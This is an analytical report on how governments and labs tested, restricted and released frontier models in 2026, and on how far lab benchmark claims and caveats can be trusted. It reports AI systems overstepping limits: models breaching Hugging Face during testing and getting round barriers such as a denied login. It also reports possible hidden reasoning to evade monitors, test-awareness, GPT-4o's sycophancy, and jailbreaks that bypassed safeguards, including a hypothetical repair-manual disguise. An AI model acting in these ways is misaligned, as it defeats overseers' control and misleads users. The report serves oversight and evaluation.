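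The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with labs. The earliest agreements gave the government access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Google, xAI and Microsoft signed testing deals in May 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

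On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route and put security agencies in charge of it. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps:

1. **Designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability.
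2. **Government access.** The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. **Partner access.** The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though many press reports count them back from the public release. If the government uses all 30 days and the partners then have the model to themselves for 20, the public waits 50 days. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage can last. It also states that none of this authorizes a mandatory licence, so a developer can decline to take part.

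The order does not mention CAISI, the body with the most experience in this work. A source told Axios' *AI+ Government* in June that CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House was still drafting the order.

The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. An official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials showed the framework to invited companies on 4 August but did not let them photograph it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for the records, reached an agreement with the administration in September, but by early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses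 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it.

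The framework leaves out open-weight models, although officials could add them later, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). This is an odd gap in a system of pre-release checks, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their makers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA voluntarily.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Evaluators can then test the safeguards as well as the model, but the lab has little time to act on what they find. A review at that stage would also have come too late to prevent the July breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during internal testing.

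On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed a further voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, developers of frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

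### Withdrawal: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its security partners on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, which took them off the market. The government had signed an order ten days earlier that disclaimed any power to license models, and it issued the directive under an older power.

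The directive was an export control. The Commerce Department's general power to control exports of civilian technology comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though Anthropic said only that the government had cited "national security authorities". *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

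Americans also lost access to the models because of how export law works. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States (a "deemed export"), so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to identify foreign nationals within the country, such as a Canadian engineer in Ohio, and the foreign staff of every company whose software sent requests to the models. Some of its own employees were foreign nationals. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

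The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

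Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities described in the report. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The bypass therefore gave about zero uplift over the models people could already use.

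This is good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but it can't show what else the technique might have unlocked with more work. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake in the result. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reached the same view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risk beyond those posed by other public models and said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

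The government has said little in its own defence. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that officials feared jailbreaks would give users the abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous, and that Amazon's findings convinced them such jailbreaks were imminent. There is a reasonable argument for the suspension, because the public had the same underlying model as the vetted partners, restricted only by safeguards, and outsiders had found a way past one of those safeguards within three days. Officials could not know at first how serious the flaw was, and they could reverse a suspension. That might justify a pause of a few days while experts checked. It is much harder to justify keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks once the comparison with other models was available.

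The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and he allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that his letter mentioned no change to the restrictions on Fable 5. The version without cyber safeguards therefore returned first, to a small vetted group, while the safer version remained unavailable. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

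By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which inconvenienced customers even though the technique it blocked had given attackers nothing new.

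In addition to the classifier, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for the testers' research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. The company described some of this as existing work and some as new. Nobody has made public which of these steps, if any, the government had required. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the government's order had ruled out preclearance.

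### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that a lab and a government had no shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores what an attacker gains (capability gain and breadth) and how soon the jailbreak could cause harm (ease of weaponisation and discoverability).

In a hypothetical case, a researcher disguises her requests as questions for a repair manual and gets a hosted model to write working attacks on one brand of office router. The model writes each attack in an hour, while an expert with other tools would need a week. She needs 40 skilled attempts to make the trick work, and she reports it privately. A month later, somebody posts a refined prompt that works the first time.

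| Criterion | When she reports it | After the prompt is online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far beyond existing tools does it take the user? | High: an hour instead of a week | High |
| Breadth: for how many different attacks does it work? | Low: one brand of router | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort turns it into an attack? | Low: 40 skilled attempts | High: one attempt |
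| Discoverability: how easily can others get it? | Low: a private report | High: anyone can find it |

The jailbreak gives an attacker the same thing in both columns, but the lab may have weeks to train and test a better classifier in the first and only hours in the second. In the second, it might have to block all questions about routers while it works on the classifier.

Anthropic's June proposal gave no formula for combining the four scores. Adding them would be a mistake, because a jailbreak with no capability gain could score highest on the other three and still be useless to an attacker. Amazon's technique may have been close to this, since it sounds easy to use but produced nothing that weaker models couldn't. Officials who judged it by how easily it bypassed the safeguards would have been alarmed, but Anthropic judged it by what it produced and was not.

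A common scale would make such a disagreement easier to find, but someone would still have to do the scoring. Several of the companies drafting the scale make models it would cover, so a government would need the staff and access to check the companies' scores.

### Customer approval: GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI opened its strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers, whom it did not name.

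OpenAI described the approval process as sharing customers' names with the government and getting feedback. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) add in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company expected to extend the list the following week. The process resembles the joint choice of partners in the executive order, but the framework for that joint choice did not exist yet. The government had no published criteria for approving customers and offered no appeal to those it rejected.

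A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it. OpenAI rated the model below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI still acknowledged that it could not foresee every risk, especially if someone combined the model with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release.

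According to ABC News, OpenAI agreed to the limit but objected to the precedent, saying that government control over who gets a model should not become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The model later became generally available.

OpenAI called its participation voluntary, and legally it was. But the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's best product, and the same Commerce Secretary was discussing the launch with Altman. Few companies would have risked refusing. However, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation.

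### Duties to publish and to report

Publication laws let the lab decide whether to release a model but require it to publish its reasoning. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies that do not sign the code must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
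|---|---|---|---|
| By launch | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on the model's risks and safeguards | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Similar publication duties |
| After an incident | Report serious incidents to regulators, first within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Tell the state within 15 days; tell an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Tell the state within 72 hours |
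| Status | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The California column describes the duties of large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In Europe, companies send their documents mainly to the regulator and publish summaries only where that helps manage the risk. The public can therefore read more about a new model under California's rules, though the European regulator may know more than California's.

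The usefulness of an incident law depends on how it defines an incident. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control or theft of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and began in a test. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that state laws do not cover what happened there, and the White House framework has no process for reporting such incidents publicly. OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway, but a company with a smaller or more embarrassing incident might not.

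The state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a federal system and temporarily override some state AI laws. As of September, Congress had not passed a law on incident reporting.

### Should governments have the final say?

The first argument for giving governments authority over releases is that labs have a conflict of interest when they apply their own thresholds. The people a hacker attacks with a model have no say in whether it is released. A government can also require the same delay of every lab, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to less careful competitors.

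Anthropic accepts much of this. Even while protesting the June directive, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The dispute is therefore mostly about how a government should use this power, and the government used it badly in June 2026.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, called the policy ad hoc and transactional. He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said the country had been under an informal licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Companies under such a regime can't tell in advance what they must do, and their customers could lose a product they rely on with little warning.

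Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it must state its grounds and, except in urgent cases, let the company respond first. Under these rules, a company in Anthropic's position would at least know what it was accused of. Nobody knows yet how well the process would work against a fast-moving threat.

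Favouritism is harder to prove. Anthropic, which had been in a public dispute with the Pentagon for months, received a binding order, while OpenAI received a request. One innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. But the government has published no criteria that would let anyone check whether it treated the two companies alike.

The secrecy of the August framework makes this worse, because the largest companies have seen the rules while smaller and open-source developers mostly have not. Stan (2026) makes this objection in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and Semafor reports a related worry that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, would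 disagree about nearly everything the framework should contain, but both criticised its secrecy (Fortune, 2026).

It is sensible for the NSA to keep its hacking tests secret, because labs could train models to score well or badly on published tests, and attackers might learn from them too. But this doesn't justify hiding how the process works or who qualifies as a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models independently, since they already hold security clearances and do not depend on the labs for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the US standards agency would publish the criteria for partners.

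An independent assessor would add time and cost to each review, but one could have been useful in June. The assessor would have needed only Amazon's report and ordinary access to weaker public models to check whether those models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. That work could have started on the evening of 12 June, without relying on Anthropic for the answer.

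## What labs claim about a new model, and the caveats

When a lab launches a model, most of what the public knows about it comes from the lab. Officials, security teams and customers often have to act on that information before many outsiders have tested the model. A typical announcement includes benchmark scores, demonstrations, customer testimonials and forecasts, and each needs different evidence to support it.

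### Four kinds of claim

A benchmark score measures how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks. It is the easiest claim to check, because an outsider can run the same tasks with the same settings. The claim fails if the outsider gets a much lower score, and the score means little if the model saw the answers in training.

A demonstration shows that a model did something at least once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A formalised proof is written so that a computer can check every step, which lets anyone with the file confirm the result. To judge whether the model would succeed again, a buyer would need to know how many attempts failed and how much people helped. Anthropic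 also credits the model with "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations. Outsiders can't test whether the migrations were infeasible without the model unless they know what else the engineers could have tried.

Labs choose which customers to quote in testimonials. Vellum, an AI software company, quotes Michael Truell of the coding company Cursor, who called Fable 5 "the state of the art model on CursorBench". His own team built CursorBench, but his claim is still more useful than the remark about Fable 5.2 in the headline of TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, which describes a feeling that nobody can refute. A record of how long the same team took to do similar jobs before and after adopting the model would be much better evidence. Customers may not even have written their own testimonials. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the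 launch testimonials as AI-written.

A forecast can be checked only if it gives a date and something to measure. Anthropic advertised Fable 5.1 as an early glimpse of how AI "will soon contribute to scientific progress", which gives neither, so no result could refute it. A forecast of danger is even harder to check if the lab then restricts the model, because the restriction may itself prevent the harm.

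### Claude Fable 5.2's launch table

Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 compares the model with two other Claude models and two rivals on 14 tests. The rows below leave out Fable 5.1.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 49.1%, "Xhigh" effort | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1%, medium effort |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
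| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work), marked against a rubric | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.8% |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo rating | 1785 | 1800 | 1569 | 1611 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2: 75.3%) | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| CyScenarioBench (long cyberattacks) | Mythos 5.2: 76.3% | 67.6%, without safeguards | GPT-6 Cyber: 61% | No score |
| Protein binder design | Mythos 5.2: 85.1% | 82.6%, without safeguards | No score | No score |

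Anthropic included results in which its new model, Fable, did worse than other models. Gemini beat it on AutomationBench. On knowledge work, Opus 5.5 got a higher Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, but Fable scored higher against the rubric, so which of the two is better depends on the scoring method.

**Effort.** Unless a note says otherwise, each score comes from the model's highest available effort setting, at which it does the most work before answering. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts the average cost at $26.54 and the average time at 44 minutes per task. The model was the most expensive of the 73 the firm compared, and the median time was about 13 minutes. A customer who chooses a cheaper setting shouldn't expect the scores in the launch table. The settings also differ within a row. Gemini's FrontierCode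 score, for example, comes from medium effort. It might do better with more effort, or medium might be its best setting.

**Safeguards.** Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so the 0.7-point gap between their Terminal-Bench-Science scores comes from either Fable's safeguards or chance. Safeguards can have a larger effect. The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

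**Restricted versions.** All the scores in the CyScenarioBench row come from models that require approval or from Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, so none of them describes what an ordinary customer gets. When an ordinary customer's request is flagged, it goes to a weaker Opus model, as with earlier versions of Fable.

How much the safeguards affect a buyer depends on how many of the buyer's tasks they flag. As an invented example, suppose Fable 5.2 would complete 80% of a company's tasks, and the fallback model, which handles flagged tasks, would complete 50%. If the safeguards flag 5% of the tasks, the company will see 78.5% completed. A security firm with 60% of its tasks flagged will see 62% completed, or 32% if it uses the API without a fallback and flagged tasks fail. Fallbacks also affected real tests of Fable 5 in June. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent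 organisations could not fully evaluate the model because of fallbacks, which reached 100% on a test called ProgramBench. The problem may be smaller now, because Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

Mythos 5.2 appears to beat GPT-6 Cyber by 15 points on CyScenarioBench, but Anthropic says in a footnote that each lab's scores come from different tasks. In June, Irregular, which makes the benchmark, confirmed to Epoch AI that scores were comparable between labs. Irregular may have changed the benchmark since, or it may consider the different tasks equally hard. Either way, buyers should not treat the 15-point gap as a direct comparison.

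Gemini has no score on seven of the 14 tests. On three of those seven, including protein design, Anthropic compares its model only with other Claude models, so the results show progress since Fable 5.1 but not whether Anthropic leads the field.

### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark stops being useful when models approach the highest score its tasks allow, or when the answers get into the models' training data. Both happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI helped curate in 2024. Each problem comes from a bug report in an open-source project. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works.

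OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

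The 59.4% is a share of the hard problems that OpenAI checked. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left only about three points for legitimate improvement.

Models may have solved some SWE-bench Verified tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included an option from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that option, but the task description didn't mention it. OpenAI then tested models from three labs, including its own, and got each to reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

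OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Yet the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and a model can pass others by guessing luckily or remembering the original code.

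Newer tests can have the same problem. The security company Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions from its own coding test because the model had recalled the published fixes from training. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that, in the remaining results, the model was faster and cheaper than Fable 5.1 but no better at writing secure code. Anthropic's table shows a FrontierCode score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1. Both results can be right, because code can work well and still be easy to attack.

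### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its best-known examples were a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, both operating systems. Anthropic said that, without human help, the model had found the FreeBSD flaw and built an attack that gave full control of a machine. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*.

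Anthropic's system card reports that most of the model's successful Firefox exploits relied on two bugs. A high success rate can therefore show that the model reliably exploits those two bugs without showing that it can exploit many different ones. For example, if 80 of 100 attempts succeed and 70 of the successes use the same two bugs, the other ten are a better guide to how the model would do on a browser with both bugs fixed.

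Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, also challenged the claim in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort reports giving eight cheaper models the faulty FreeBSD function and some context about how it worked. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one small model worked out the whole problem.

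An obvious objection is that pointing a model to the faulty code removes most of the work, and Fort's later results support it. He gave six of the models both the faulty function and the corrected one, three times each. All six found the flaw every time, but three also reported a flaw in the corrected code every time. Only one model was right in every run. A model that wrongly flagged half of 10,000 sound functions would produce 5,000 false alarms for someone to check. Fort says his experiments don't show that open models can find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

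AISLE answered with a second experiment. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanning program using equally small models detected the same FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. The program also found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. This weakens the objection considerably, but the method's cost still depends on how many false alarms people must check. AISLE also has a commercial reason to argue that the system around a model matters more than the model.

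The small models did worse at building attacks. The exploit for the FreeBSD flaw needed over 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at once. Mythos Preview split the instructions across 15 requests. Fort gave the other models the size limit, and none proposed this solution. Several suggested alternatives that looked plausible, but he did not test them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles results from about 15 cyber benchmarks and concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some of the public disagreement about the model came from confusion between versions. An early version performed much like GPT-5.5, while the one partners received in April was clearly stronger.

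Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was better than older models at finding flaws. Reported vulnerabilities jumped when the partners got the model, but the partners also had usage credits from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, which is heavily checked and had already been scanned by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools at finding problems.

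Anthropic's Mythos model may have other practical benefits. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Cisco executive said it scanned large amounts of code much faster and helped experts reduce false alarms. Another person said it could find more with a weaker prompt, which matters for less skilled attackers as well as defenders.

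The evidence supports Anthropic's claim about exploits but does not settle its claim about discovery. Giving an older model the same code, budget and surrounding software would test the discovery claim directly. In April few people could run that test. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the role of humans in its findings was unclear. The UK government's AI Security Institute did have access, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. This description is more modest than Anthropic's and probably fairer.

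### What the caveats claim

A caveat is also a claim, and some commit a lab to very little.

When a lab reports "no evidence of" a problem, the strength of that claim depends on how thoroughly the problem was searched for. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 100 runs, and about a 5% chance of showing none in 300. So 300 runs without a failure are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but only in situations like those tested. Anthropic wrote in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How much weight that finding deserves depends on how many hours the attackers spent and how skilled they were.

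A lab's statement that it has not seen evidence of a problem is weakest when the problem is hard to detect. OpenAI said it had "not seen evidence" that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this as a sign that the model can probably evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, lists the company's claims about hidden reasoning among several that seem unjustified. The criticism is reasonable, because OpenAI would also have seen no evidence if the model had hidden its reasoning successfully.

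A lab could honestly say it "cannot rule out" something that has a 2% chance of being true or a 60% chance. The phrase is more useful when the lab ties it to an action, such as stricter safeguards, because outsiders can check whether the lab took that action. A change in a lab's stated confidence can also be informative. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber tests.

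"In our testing" usually means that something happened under conditions the lab chose. Anthropic found in its testing that Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering tasks for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model working on parts of a job. That claim could be true even if the model did this only once, so a customer deciding whether to let it run unsupervised for a week needs to know how often it fails.

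When OpenAI launched Astra, it greeted customers with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement called the system "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, the company added to the limitations listed in the card's alignment section. It now warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and tells readers to weigh the good results alongside the remaining failures, the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

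On the same day, OpenAI revised a section on how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. It clarified that it had measured only the model's written reasoning, and it removed a chart to reduce confusion. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly. OpenAI described only the HealthBench change as correcting an error.

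The September additions did not withdraw the claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the card contains good evidence for it. In one test, the models ran into a barrier at work that they should have respected, such as a denied login. At maximum effort, Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. That is a big improvement, and OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have been trained on it. But customers should still supervise a model that ignores nearly one barrier in five, even in mostly low-stakes cases. The comparison with Sol was true from the start, but the card needed a clearer warning against reading it as a guarantee.

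### Incentives and independent tests

Labs have reasons to overstate their models' ability. High scores help them win customers and hire researchers, and OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) describes how scores in the Astra announcement kept changing after it was first published on 3 September. The reported hallucination rate, which is how often the model makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and was back at 4.2% the next day. Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

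OpenAI said it was fixing the numbers to give its best estimates. Some changes favoured Anthropic, so the original errors may have come more from haste than from a plan to mislead. But people who read the page on the first evening saw a flattering version. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said Astra's system card gave barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

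Even an accurate score can mislead. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, with a score of 99.9%. The organisation that runs the benchmark confirmed the score, but Astra achieved it with an especially powerful harness, the set of tools around the model. With the standard harness, Astra scored 63%, which was still the best score of any public model.

Labs have reasons both to publicize a model's dangers and to play them down. A warning can serve as advertising, as critics said of both GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. But officials may also act on it, as they did with Fable 5 in June, and a rating such as Astra's "Critical" requires stronger safeguards. A lab could try to impress customers without these burdens by describing its model as highly capable and harmless.

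Independent testers can correct for some of this. Artificial Analysis runs models through the same tests and reports cost and time next to the score. It tested Fable 5.2 with the default fallback switched on, so its score of 65, the highest on its index, applies to the product customers can buy. Epoch AI compares models over time and separates claims a lab has combined, as it did with claims about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

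Neither Artificial Analysis's index nor Epoch AI's cyber index is completely independent of the labs' own evidence. Several benchmarks in Anthropic's launch table, including FrontierCode 2.0, are also part of Artificial Analysis's index, so a flaw in one of those benchmarks would affect both the table and the index. Epoch AI's cyber index includes scores that labs reported in system cards and launch posts. Combining scores reduces the influence of any one test, but it can't correct a mistake the labs share.

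A lab's statements are more credible when they go against its interest in selling its most expensive model. On the same page as the launch table, Anthropic recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. Mowshowitz likewise concluded a week after the launch that Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better for most ordinary purposes.

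## Finding and correcting failures after launch

Tests before launch can show that a failure is rare, but a popular model answers so many people that rare failures still happen often. If a lab runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. At that rate, a billion conversations would include 3 million failures.

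After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate may still be as high as about 3/n. To be confident of fewer than 3,000 failures in a billion conversations, a lab would need a million trials without a failure. The calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use. Test writers can't anticipate everything people will ask, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with a customer.

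### The tools

Labs therefore keep looking for failures during and after a launch, roughly in this order:

1. **Release to a small share of traffic.** The lab first sends a small part of its traffic, often called a canary group, to the new version. In 10,000 conversations, a failure that happens once in 1,000 will show up about ten times. One that happens once in 100,000 has only a 10% chance of showing up at all.
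2. **Comparison of versions.** In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old one. The lab compares their ratings and how they use the model. This isolates the effect of the change, but only on the things the lab measures.
3. **Classifiers on live use.** Automated systems search real conversations for failures, mostly of kinds their designers already know about. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a way to find unknown ones, in which a reasoning model uses people's responses to detect that an answer was wrong and diagnose why.
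4. **User reports.** People press a thumbs-down button or file a bug report. They can describe failures the lab never thought of, but only those they notice.
5. **Bug bounties.** Outsiders search deliberately for weaknesses, so they may quickly find one that ordinary use would reveal once in millions of conversations. Their findings say little about how often ordinary users run into it.
6. **Rollback.** The lab withdraws the new version and restores the previous one.

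### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used several of these tools on an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, but still released a version that was obviously sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

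The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

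People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI initially assessed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier chats made the sycophancy worse.

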